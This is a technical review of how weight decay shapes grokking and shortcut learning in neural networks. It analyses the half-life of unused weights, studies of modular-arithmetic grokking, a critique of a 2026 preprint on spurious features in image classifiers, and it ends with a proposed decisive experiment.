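Comparing norms shows which solution has the smaller penalty, but training may never reach that solution. Networks often learn a shortcut first, and once they have also memorised the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, the training loss is close to zero. Weight decay then has to move the weights from one solution that fits the training data to another.

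### The half-life of an unused weight

With learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, $t$ steps of weight decay multiply a weight that receives no gradient by about $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. The number of steps that halves it is therefore

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda}.$$

The half-life is about 690 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=1$, as in some small experiments on modular arithmetic. It is about 69,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.0001$, a common choice for image networks.

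Momentum shortens the half-life if the penalty is part of the gradient. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, analysed linear models trained this way and found that the decay time scales as $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of the previous step that carries over. With the usual $\beta=0.9$, decay is ten times faster than it would be without momentum. AdamW applies its decay separately from the gradient, so momentum does not speed it up.

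This applies only to weights that receive no gradient. If a weight still lowers the loss, its gradient keeps decay from shrinking it to zero. Suppose a single weight $w$ on a feature of scale 1 classifies every example correctly. Under the logistic loss, the gradient pushes the weight up with strength $1/(1+e^w)$, and decay pulls it down with strength $\lambda w$. The two balance at $w\approx 7.2$ for $\lambda=0.0001$ and at $w\approx 3.4$ for $\lambda=0.01$, so a penalty a hundred times stronger only roughly halves the weight, however long training lasts.

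The gradient also counteracts weight decay on a shortcut that the network still uses. Weight decay can remove the shortcut only if another solution fits the examples instead, so that the gradient no longer maintains the shortcut.

### Drifting between solutions

The earlier Waterbirds example without exceptions shows how weight decay can remove a learned solution, and how this can go wrong. The bird has scale 1 and the background scale 2, and we train a linear model with squared error and a very small penalty. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background. It fits every training example, so the gradient of the squared error is zero.

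Decay pulls both weights towards zero, and the gradient immediately restores the fit. The weights therefore drift slowly along the line of solutions that fit the data, towards the minimum-norm solution of 0.2 on the bird and 0.4 on the background. The distance to that solution halves with every half-life. After one half-life the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and a new exception still has a positive margin of 0.2. After two they are 0.4 and 0.3, and the margin is $-0.2$. Weight decay has turned a pure core solution into a shortcut without ever noticeably raising the training error.

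Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a general version of this two-stage process. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, training first follows the path it would take without a penalty, until it reaches a set of solutions it can't improve. At a time of order $1/\lambda$, it starts to drift along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The theorem assumes that the set is smooth and that unpenalised training converges to finite weights. The second assumption excludes ordinary classification losses on separable data.

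Boursier and colleagues stress that their result concerns optimisation and does not by itself imply better test performance. The drift is also local, so it can stop at a local minimum of the norm, such as those in the deeper diagonal networks described earlier.

### Grokking

The best-studied case of one solution replacing another is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training set and generalises only much later. Power and colleagues discovered it while training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic tasks.

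Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Their one-layer transformer had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of $\lambda=1$. Each epoch was a single step on the whole training set.

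The trained network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, combines the two rotations, and reads off the answer. It does this at five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from the outputs to measure the remaining training performance, which had to come from memorising. They also removed everything except these frequencies to see how well the general method worked alone.

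Nanda and colleagues found three phases. In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, it developed the general method while the training and test losses hardly changed. Performance on test pairs improved suddenly only in the third phase, which they call cleanup. In this phase, which lasted until about step 14,000, the network lost most of what it had memorised. The sum of squared weights fell gradually in the second phase and sharply during cleanup.

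The second phase lasted long enough for weight decay alone to halve the memorising weights more than 11 times, shrinking them about 3,000-fold. Yet they still spoiled the test predictions at the end of the phase, so the gradient must have maintained them until the general method was strong enough to fit the training pairs.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because the general method needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. In their experiments, networks trained without regularisation did not grok. The timing of the fall in weight norm is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

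### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) derived predictions from the norm argument in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In their terms, a circuit is an internal mechanism that produces outputs from inputs, and it is efficient if it produces large outputs with a small weight norm. On their account, grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first, and weight decay later shifts norm to the general circuit.

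They checked the logic in a small simulation where each circuit was a fixed lookup table and the model had to learn the strength of each. When the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn, the test loss fell late. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell without a delay.

Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because each new training example adds something to memorise and so increases the norm needed for the same outputs. A general circuit already gives the right answer for the new example, so its norm stays the same. At some critical dataset size, memorising and the general circuit are equally efficient.

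The earlier linear example has such a point at 1,000 examples. With a core feature of scale 1 and noise of squared length 1,000, memorising $n$ examples without using any feature takes a squared norm of $n/1000$, while the core solution takes 1. Memorising therefore needs a smaller norm than the core solution below 1,000 examples and a larger one above.

Varma and colleagues tested the effect of data size by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that used almost nothing but the general circuit. The norm needed to produce outputs of a given size rose with the number of examples in the memorising networks but stayed flat in the general ones. This norm varied a lot between random starts, though, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones.

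### Weight decay can also remove the general solution

If efficiency decides which solution a network keeps, memorisation should also be able to replace a general solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. The general circuit still fitted every example in the subset, but when the subset was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to almost zero. They call this effect ungrokking.

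The size at which accuracy collapsed didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The norm comparison predicts this for a weak penalty, since multiplying both penalties by the same number doesn't change which is smaller. Stronger decay can speed up the replacement, but within this range it can't change which solution the network ends up with.

Near the critical dataset size, the circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six finished with delayed and only partial generalisation, which the researchers call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. Their theory allows semi-grokking but does not strictly require it, so ungrokking is stronger evidence for the theory.

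The theory treats weight decay as an L2 penalty, but the transformers in the experiments were trained with AdamW, whose weight decay isn't equivalent to any L2 penalty. The measured norms still support the efficiency account, but they don't show that the L2 norm is exactly what AdamW reduces.

### An early phase and a late phase

A theorem in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the switch can be sudden. It covers homogeneous networks that start with zero output and with weights multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$. With weights this large, tiny changes in their direction are enough to fit the training data, so the network keeps its initial features and behaves like a linear model built on them.

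Meanwhile, decay shrinks the initial weights as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. They lose their large scale at about

$$t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha,$$

which is $\log_2\alpha$ half-lives, or 6.6 half-lives for $\alpha=100$. Until just before this time, the network gives the maximum-margin solution for its initial features. Just after it, the network approaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest weights overall. Those conditions don't guarantee that it is the true minimum.

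In the two-layer diagonal networks described earlier, this is a switch from the smallest L2 norm to the smallest L1 norm, provided training finds the true minimum. Lyu and colleagues tested this switch on inputs with 100,000 entries, only three of which determined the label. Minimizing the L1 norm identifies those three entries from far fewer examples than minimizing the L2 norm, and test accuracy jumped to 100% late in training.

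They then built data that suited the L2 solution instead. The network reached 100% test accuracy early, but its accuracy fell to nearly 50% with further training. They call this misgrokking.

The same switch could help or harm a network with a shortcut. In the earlier comparison of the two norms, when there were no exceptions, the L1 solution relied on the background even more than the L2 solution did, so late training would strengthen the shortcut. With exceptions and widely spread noise, the L1 solution used only the core feature, so late training would remove the shortcut.

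### How much decay replacement needs

The half-life gives a rough idea of the waiting time. Lyu and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer network on modular addition with a learning rate of 0.002 and $\lambda=0.0001$, which gives a half-life of about 3.5 million steps. The network fitted the training set within a million steps and generalised after about ten million.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied weight decay more systematically, again on modular addition, with ten runs at each strength and a learning rate of 0.001. The table adds the half-life for comparison.

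| Penalty strength λ | Half-life in steps | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to grokking | Same time in half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69,000 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 6,900 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 2,300 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1,400 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 690 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 350 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 126 |
| 5 | 140 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

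As weight decay increases from 0.1 to 1, the number of steps before the switch falls sixfold, but the wait stays within two or three half-lives. Above that range, the penalty interferes with learning. In Nanda and colleagues' network, grokking took about 14 half-lives, so the half-life alone doesn't determine the delay. The general solution also has to form, which takes much longer when there is less training data.

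Other experiments found the same rise and fall at different strengths. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without decay, 90% at $\lambda=0.1$ and none at $\lambda=1$. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every run with decay of up to 0.003 grokked, while the runs without decay did not within 15,000 epochs. A decay of 0.01 prevented the network from fitting even the training set. The useful range therefore depends on the task and optimiser.

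### Grokking without weight decay

The 20% of runs that grokked without weight decay are evidence against any account in which decay is essential. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) had already shown delayed generalisation in two-layer networks without weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training.

In their explanation, the network first fits the data using its initial features, which is called lazy training, and only later learns features that suit the task. Multiplying the output by a large constant lets the network fit the data with smaller weight changes, which prolongs the lazy phase. In their experiments, raising this constant lengthened the delay before the network generalized, and lowering it eliminated grokking.

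Varma and colleagues concede that such cases make their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself tends to produce efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This is plausible for classification losses, since gradient descent slowly approaches large-margin solutions even without weight decay.

Without weight decay, a network trained with squared error stops changing once it fits its training labels exactly, because the gradient is then zero. Boursier and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. But the regression networks of Kumar and colleagues had not fitted the data perfectly when they started to generalise, and a small remaining error is enough to keep training going.

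Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, worked this out for a model close to the shortcut setting. One weak core feature, of scale $\varepsilon$, gives the label exactly, and $d$ nuisance features are random noise. The weight on the core feature is a product of two trainable numbers, so it grows slowly from a small start, while the model quickly uses the noise to fit most of the training labels. Let $q$ be the share of the labels' variance that the noise can't fit. At the end of training, the core feature contributes a share

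$$\theta_*=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

of the correct output. Without decay, this share is 1 whenever there are more examples than nuisance features, because the remaining error keeps strengthening the core feature. Decay is unnecessary here, and too much of it is harmful. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $q$ is about 0.1, so the core share is about 0.9 at $\lambda=0.0001$ and zero at $\lambda=0.001$.

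With more nuisance features than examples, the model can memorise every label. If the core feature is weak, memorising takes a smaller weight norm than using that feature, and even a small weight decay penalty then shrinks the core weight to zero. Test accuracy ends at 50%, the same as guessing.

### Numerical errors

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, give a different reason why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, most of its gradient goes into making all the outputs larger, which lowers the loss without changing any predictions.

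Eventually limited numerical precision ends training. The loss depends on a sum of exponentials, one for each class. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $10^{-7}$ to 1 leaves the 1 unchanged. When the correct class's output leads the others by roughly 16, the other terms no longer change the sum, the computed loss is exactly zero, and the example stops pushing the correct output up. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

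They tested the explanation by replacing the exponentials with a function that grows more slowly. Networks without regularisation then grokked on the standard tasks, although their weight norms increased substantially. In a second experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights. This part mostly scales the outputs. The networks then generalised without first memorising the training data.

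On this view, weight decay helps mainly by limiting the outputs, which keeps the gradients large enough for learning to continue. This could matter for shortcuts too, since a network that has memorised the exceptions to its shortcut also has a loss near zero. But even if the gradients allow the network to learn something else, it may not replace the shortcut with the core feature.

### Is the norm the cause?

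*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that penalties on other norms, including L1, also produce grokking, and that the L2 norm can rise while a network trained with an L1 penalty generalises. A falling L2 norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a network is abandoning its first solution.

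Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, recorded the weight norm at which a network grokked, then repeated the training while rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks still grokked at norms above and below it, so no particular norm was necessary. But a norm 10% larger roughly doubled the time the network took to grok. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

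This is evidence that the weight norm causally affects how fast a network groks, at least in networks without normalisation. Adding layer normalisation, which makes the output less dependent on the size of the weights, changed the effect. The work is a preprint from the same group as *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, and its main experiments use modular addition.

### From memorising to shortcuts

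A network that relies on a shortcut resembles one that is about to grok, because both have learned an easy solution that fits the training data when a better one exists. If the core solution needs less norm and the network has begun to learn it, weight decay can shift weight towards it over several half-lives. Ungrokking suggests that a network can also switch from the core feature to the shortcut, for instance if it continues training on data with very few exceptions to the shortcut.

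The comparison fails when more data is added, because a shortcut solution memorises only the exceptions. In the earlier linear example with a spurious feature of scale 10, pure memorising incurs a larger weight decay penalty than the core feature at 1,000 examples. The shortcut reaches that point at about 5,000 examples if 5% are exceptions, and at about 25,000 if 1% are. If all the additional data matches the shortcut, the shortcut never reaches it. If the core feature is noisy, the shortcut can keep the lower penalty at any dataset size.

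Shortcuts, unlike memorised answers, also work on most new examples. Training on fresh data at every step would remove the benefit of memorising, but the background would still predict the label correctly for 95% of new Waterbirds images.

Modular addition is unusual because there is little middle ground between learning its exact rule and memorising the examples. Varma and colleagues attribute the sharp jump in accuracy to this gap, and expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. An image network might recognise some birds by their shape and others by the water behind them, so any replacement of the shortcut could be gradual and incomplete. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, nevertheless treat grokking and the loss of shortcuts as one process, assuming that the shortcut has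 the larger norm.

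## Do image classifiers drop a spurious feature under weight decay?

In a March 2026 preprint, Truong and Truong claim that image classifiers drop a spurious feature under weight decay, but their own experiments give this claim little support. They argue that shortcut solutions have a larger norm than core solutions, so weight decay slowly moves a network from the shortcut to the core feature, after a delay that one can calculate.

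### The predicted delay

The theory makes three main assumptions. Some weights fit the training data through the shortcut, and others fit it through the core feature. Every shortcut solution has a squared norm of at least $V_{\text{sc}}$, while some core solution has a squared norm of at most $V_{\text{core}}$, which is smaller. And training reaches a shortcut solution first. The predicted delay before the network switches is then

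$$T=\Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{core}}}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". For example, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and $\lambda=0.1$ would take about 5,500 steps to shrink the squared norm to a third if no gradient opposed it. On CIFAR-10 that is 28 passes over the data in batches of 256.

Truong and Truong expect three regimes. Under weak decay, the network keeps the shortcut because training ends too soon. Under intermediate decay, it learns the shortcut and later switches to the core feature. Under strong decay, it can't fit the training data at all.

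The proof assumes that the loss has no gradient anywhere in the shortcut region, so that decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor at each step, and it counts the steps until the squared norm reaches $V_{\text{core}}$. This doesn't show that the network reaches the core solution, because shrinking every weight of a linear model by the same factor doesn't change which feature it relies on. In practice, the gradient would also oppose the decay as soon as the outputs shrank.

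### Which solution has the larger norm?

The claim depends on the shortcut having the larger norm, and the preprint isn't consistent about this. Truong and Truong first argue that a shortcut puts all its predictive power into a few directions, which then need large weights. But to explain why training finds the shortcut first, they say it has the lower norm and is therefore closer to the small starting weights. They assume the lower norm again when they extend the theory to language models. If the shortcut has the lower norm, weight decay favours keeping it.

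The argument about few directions also leaves out the feature's scale. In the main experiment, the spurious feature is a coloured border four pixels wide around a CIFAR-10 image. The border covers 448 of the 1,024 pixels (44%), all in the same colour. By the earlier norm comparison, a feature of this scale needs only small weights. Using the shortcut could still require large weights if the network also has to memorise many exceptions.

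The preprint cites norm ratios of 3 to 37 as evidence for its ordering, and attributes the 37 to CIFAR-10. But the only ratio of 37 in its detailed results comes from CelebA and compares networks trained with weak and strong decay. That ratio shows that stronger decay gives smaller weights, not that a shortcut solution has a larger norm than a core solution.

### Coloured borders on CIFAR-10

Truong and Truong trained a six-layer convolutional network without normalisation on images with coloured borders. Each of the ten classes had its own colour, and 95% of the training images had the border colour of their class. They trained for 200 epochs using AdamW with seven strengths of weight decay, then tested on images without borders. The table adds the approximate number of half-lives in each run, accounting for the falling learning rate.

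| Penalty strength λ | Half-lives in the run | Fall in squared norm from its peak | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | 0.03–0.3 | under 1% | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | 1.4–9 | up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | 14–29 | 42–64% | 26–44% |

The numbers in the text show that accuracy was highest under weak decay, where the run was too short for decay to remove anything. The caption of the corresponding figure contradicts them. It places the peak, about 58%, at intermediate decay and presents it as confirmation that the network had switched to real features.

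The delay was also predicted to be proportional to $1/\lambda$, but Truong and Truong report a correlation of −0.43. They still count five of six predictions as confirmed on this dataset, though three of the five could hold even if the network had not dropped the border. Two concern only the norm, which peaked and then fell, and fell further under stronger decay. The third is that repeated runs gave similar results.

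They also varied how often the border matched the class, with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% when 50% of the borders matched, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2%, the same as guessing, at 100%. They argue that a stronger correlation widens the norm gap and so delays the switch. The norm comparison suggests the opposite, because a border that always matches leaves no exceptions to memorise. The shortcut's norm is then at its smallest, so weight decay does not push the network to drop it.

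Most of these results seem to come from single runs. The preprint's summary lists 13 runs on CIFAR-10, which matches one run at each of seven penalty strengths and three other correlation strengths, plus three repeats of the central setting. But two captions mention averages over three or four runs. No independent group appears to have replicated the experiments.

### Larger networks

Results from ResNet18 fit the three regimes better. These are the accuracies without borders, in per cent:

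| Penalty strength λ | ResNet18 without normalisation | ResNet18 with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60.0 | 73.9 |
| 0.1 | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| 1.0 | 49.5 | 74.7 |

Both networks did best at the middle strength. The gain of almost 10 points without normalisation is the strongest evidence in the preprint. The gain of 4 points with batch normalisation is less convincing. Truong and Truong say they compared the architectures using one random seed. The small network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across four seeds. If ResNet18 varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points.

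Weight decay could also have produced both gains by helping the networks recognise objects in new images, as it often does whether or not the training data contains a shortcut. Ruling this out would require training the same networks on images with randomly coloured borders. If the same penalty raised accuracy by the same amount there, it would have improved object recognition in general without specifically reducing reliance on the border.

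With group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within each image, the squared norm fell by 67% at $\lambda=0.1$. This was almost the same as with batch normalisation, but accuracy without borders was far lower, at 50.5%. Truong and Truong conclude that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient for the switch. However, their small network is evidence that it isn't necessary, since that network did best when its norm hardly fell.

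They attribute the advantage of batch normalisation to stronger decay on high-variance channels, which they think carry the shortcut. But their formula multiplies the decay by $1/\sigma_c^2$, where $\sigma_c$ is the channel's standard deviation, so high-variance channels get weaker decay. Batch normalisation would also undo most of the shrinkage before it affected the output.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

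On Waterbirds, Truong and Truong trained the small network from random weights at six penalty strengths. The squared norm at the end of training was 937 under the weakest penalty and 276 under the strongest, but worst-group accuracy was between 7.2% and 9.3% at all six strengths, so a network can lose most of its squared norm and still depend on the background.

The runs with penalties up to 0.1 were too short to reveal much about slow removal, because 100 epochs in batches of 64 lasted at most about half of one half-life. The run at $\lambda=1$ lasted more than five half-lives, but worst-group accuracy was no better. The network may not have learned enough about the birds for decay to shift weight towards them. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) note in *Complexity Matters* that networks trained on Waterbirds from random weights fail to learn the core feature at all, which is why most experiments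 start from a pretrained network.

The CelebA experiment has the opposite problem. The label was whether the person smiles, instead of the usual hair colour, and blond hair was the spurious feature. The results are averages over two seeds:

| Penalty strength λ | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.2% | 87.0% |

Worst-group accuracy was only 2 or 3 points below the average, so these networks barely relied on the shortcut. Stronger weight decay slightly lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap.

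Truong and Truong argue that their framework predicts the failures on both datasets. They introduce a condition called clean norm separation, which requires the norm to closely track the switch from the shortcut to the core feature. They score it at about 1 for modular arithmetic, 0.5 to 0.7 for CIFAR-10, 0 for Waterbirds and −0.11 for CelebA. But they formulated the condition after seeing that the delay law failed, and their definition doesn't explain how to calculate the score. To test the condition as a prediction, someone would have to measure it before training a network with weight decay and then see whether the network switches.

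### Why a falling norm is weak evidence

The total norm combines the weights for every feature, including those for memorised examples, so it can fall while reliance on the spurious feature grows. In the earlier ridge example, a penalty of 0.1 lowered the squared norm from 1 to 0.58 while the spurious weight rose from 0 to 0.225.

Measuring each layer separately doesn't solve this, because each layer's norm still combines the weights for borders with those for objects. In the small CIFAR-10 network, the squared norm of the last layer fell 45% from its peak, and that of the first layer fell 31%. Truong and Truong infer that the last layer stops using the border first. Their descriptions of the total norm also conflict. In the layer analysis, it grows throughout training at $\lambda=0.1$, but in the comparison of architectures, the norm of the same network at the same penalty peaks at epoch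 50 or 60 and then declines.

A better solution also doesn't always have a smaller norm. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports that the norm grows when networks learn sparse parity, a task in which the label is the product of a few inputs, and that the final solution has the larger norm. The paper proves that when decay steadily shrinks the norm, a delayed switch can happen only if the first solution has the larger norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, on which the shortcut theory builds, likewise describes the separation of norms as specific to the task. Results from modular addition therefore can't establish which solution has the larger norm for birds and backgrounds, and researchers need to measure this in each new dataset.

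Even a delay of the predicted length wouldn't prove that the network had changed its features. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that models with fixed features, where training changes only how much weight each feature gets, can show the same $1/(\eta\lambda)$ scaling. Weight decay can also affect learning by raising the effective learning rate, as it does in normalised networks. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* varied learning rate and weight decay together and concluded that the effective learning rate, not the norm alone, was responsible for grokking. It adds that faster feature learning can also take a network from one poor solution to another.

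### Using a feature and retaining it

A network can stop making errors because of a spurious feature and still contain it. Qiu and colleagues measured the two separately throughout training.

Their main task uses inputs of $+1$ and $-1$. The core feature is a function of some of these inputs and determines the label. The spurious feature is a simpler function of other inputs and agrees with the label on a chosen share $p$ of examples. In one version, both features are parities (products of inputs), using 10 inputs for the core feature and 4 for the spurious one. The other version uses staircase functions, which add up products of increasing length, so that learning the short products helps with learning the longer ones. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, using fresh examples at every step.

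The first measure is the correlation between the network's predictions and each feature on data where the two features are unrelated. It is 1 if the predictions always follow the feature and 0 if they ignore it. For the second measure, Qiu and colleagues froze the hidden layer, retrained the last layer on balanced data to predict one of the features, and computed the correlation again. This decoded correlation shows whether the hidden layer still contains information about that feature, even if the original output doesn't use it.

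With $p=0.9$, the network learned the simple parity first and the core parity much later. It eventually learned the core parity perfectly, even at $p=0.99$. But at high $p$, the decoded correlation for the spurious feature stayed high long afterwards. When $p$ was about 0.6, the spurious feature faded as the network learned the core feature.

These experiments used no weight decay by default, so a network can move from a shortcut to the core feature without it. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR simulations also had no weight decay, and the spurious weights still grew and then shrank. Researchers who train only with weight decay could easily credit it with a decline that would have happened anyway.

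Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons carried the two features. They also compared the average size of the last-layer weights on these groups, before and after retraining the last layer:

| | Parity: core neurons | Parity: spurious neurons | Staircase: core neurons | Staircase: spurious neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary training | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Last layer retrained on skewed data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
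| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

After ordinary training, the weights on the spurious neurons were more than half the size of those on the core neurons. Balanced data almost eliminated the spurious weights. Retraining on the original skewed data also reduced them, and Qiu and colleagues say this works with a heavy L1 penalty. So a penalty on the last layer can reduce relative reliance on a shortcut once the core feature is available.

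The separation was similar in image networks. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer to predict the bird gave substantial weight to 135 neurons, and retraining it to predict the background gave substantial weight to 72. Only 6 neurons were in both groups.

### Why both features can survive a penalty

Qiu and colleagues report that the spurious feature also persisted when they added regularisation. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one part of the network contributes $c$ to the margin of every example. Another part contributes $s$ on matching examples and $-s$ on exceptions. The average loss is

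$$p\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(c+s)}\right)+(1-p)\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-(c-s)}\right).$$

At $p=0.95$, the value of $s$ that minimises this loss is 2.9 when the network hasn't learned the core feature. As $c$ grows, this value falls towards $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1.5, whereas Qiu and colleagues say that it tends to zero. The spurious part stays useful because it raises the margin on 19 of every 20 examples.

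Now add weight decay. In a two-layer ReLU network, the penalty for each part is proportional to its output, so let a unit of $c$ cost $\kappa$ and a unit of $s$ cost $\mu$. Start with a network that uses only the core feature. At its optimum, a little more $c$ would lower the loss by exactly as much as it raised the penalty, which is $\kappa$ per unit. A little $s$ helps on a share $p$ of examples and hurts on the rest, so it lowers the loss by only $(2p-1)\kappa$ per unit. Weight decay therefore keeps the spurious part at zero only if

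$$\frac{\mu}{\kappa}\;\ge\;2p-1.$$

In the earlier XOR example, the weight penalty was 2 for the shortcut and 2.83 for the core feature, a ratio of 0.71. With 5% exceptions, the network would drop the shortcut only if this ratio were at least 0.9, so it keeps both features. At a ratio of 0.71, it would drop the shortcut if exceptions made up more than about 15% of the data. Stronger weight decay wouldn't make the network drop the shortcut, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

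Weight decay can do harm. At $\lambda=0.01$ the optimum is roughly $c=3.0$ and $s=0.6$, which gives new exceptions a margin of about 2.4. Above $\lambda\approx0.06$, that margin becomes negative. The calculation assumes that the two features use separate neurons and that the training data is always fresh. It therefore leaves out the penalty for memorising exceptions, which would count against the shortcut in a fixed dataset.

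In their image experiments on Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues compared weight decay penalties of 0 and 0.0001 at a learning rate of 0.001. At the higher penalty, decay alone would take about 700,000 steps to halve a weight, even with a momentum of 0.9. That is more than 40,000 of their short epochs, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about what stronger decay would do.

### A case where weight decay does reduce reliance

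The best evidence in favour of weight decay comes from DecoyMNIST, where each handwritten digit has a small grey patch in a random corner. The shade of grey always matches the digit in training but is random at test time. In the ablation from *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* described earlier, the accuracy of four methods depended on the weight decay and not on the share of images with masks. That share apparently went down to zero, where these methods reduce to ordinary training with weight decay.

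This looks like the opposite of the coloured-border result, where the network could only guess after training with a spurious feature that always matched the label. The weight norm each feature requires may explain the difference. The border is large and has ten distinct colours. The patch is small, moves between corners and encodes the ten classes as shades of one colour, so telling neighbouring shades apart probably takes large weights. Recognising a digit by its shape may well require a smaller norm.

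The experiment measured accuracy only at the end of training. The networks may have learned the patch and then dropped it, or the penalty may have stopped them from ever relying on it.

No published experiment seems to have varied weight decay in a language model and tracked the model's reliance on a shortcut through training. Qiu and colleagues followed training on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, but their default AdamW settings were a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.0001. At those settings, decay alone would take about 700 million steps to halve a weight. Truong and Truong conjecture that their theory could explain why some abilities appear suddenly in larger language models. They propose tests on models with 70 million to a billion parameters but don't report running any.

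### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would first measure the norms of two networks, one trained on balanced data and the other on images whose objects carry no information about the label, so that it has to use the background and memorise the exceptions. Comparing their norms at the same margin would show which solution weight decay should favour. This comparison has to come before the main training runs, because otherwise researchers could choose the ordering of the norms to fit the result.

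The main runs would start from one network that already relies on the background and has begun to learn the bird. Copies would continue training with different penalties, including zero, for at least several half-lives. Since decay can also act through the effective learning rate, some copies should have their learning rate adjusted so that the effective rate is the same across penalties. Each setting would need enough random seeds to detect a difference of a few points.

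Throughout training, the researchers would swap the background behind the same bird and record how much the output changes. This measures reliance on the background directly, whereas accuracy on exceptions also rises when the network gets better at recognising birds. They would also test whether the background can still be decoded from the hidden layers. Finally, they would track accuracy on the training exceptions to check whether the network still fits them, and repeat the runs on balanced data to measure how much weight decay helps in general.

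If weight decay removes the shortcut, the effect of swapping backgrounds should shrink in the copies with decay, and sooner when the decay is stronger. It should shrink less or not at all in the copy without decay. A network that starts from the core solution should then stay there under the same penalties. If it instead comes to rely on the background, weight decay favours the shortcut.
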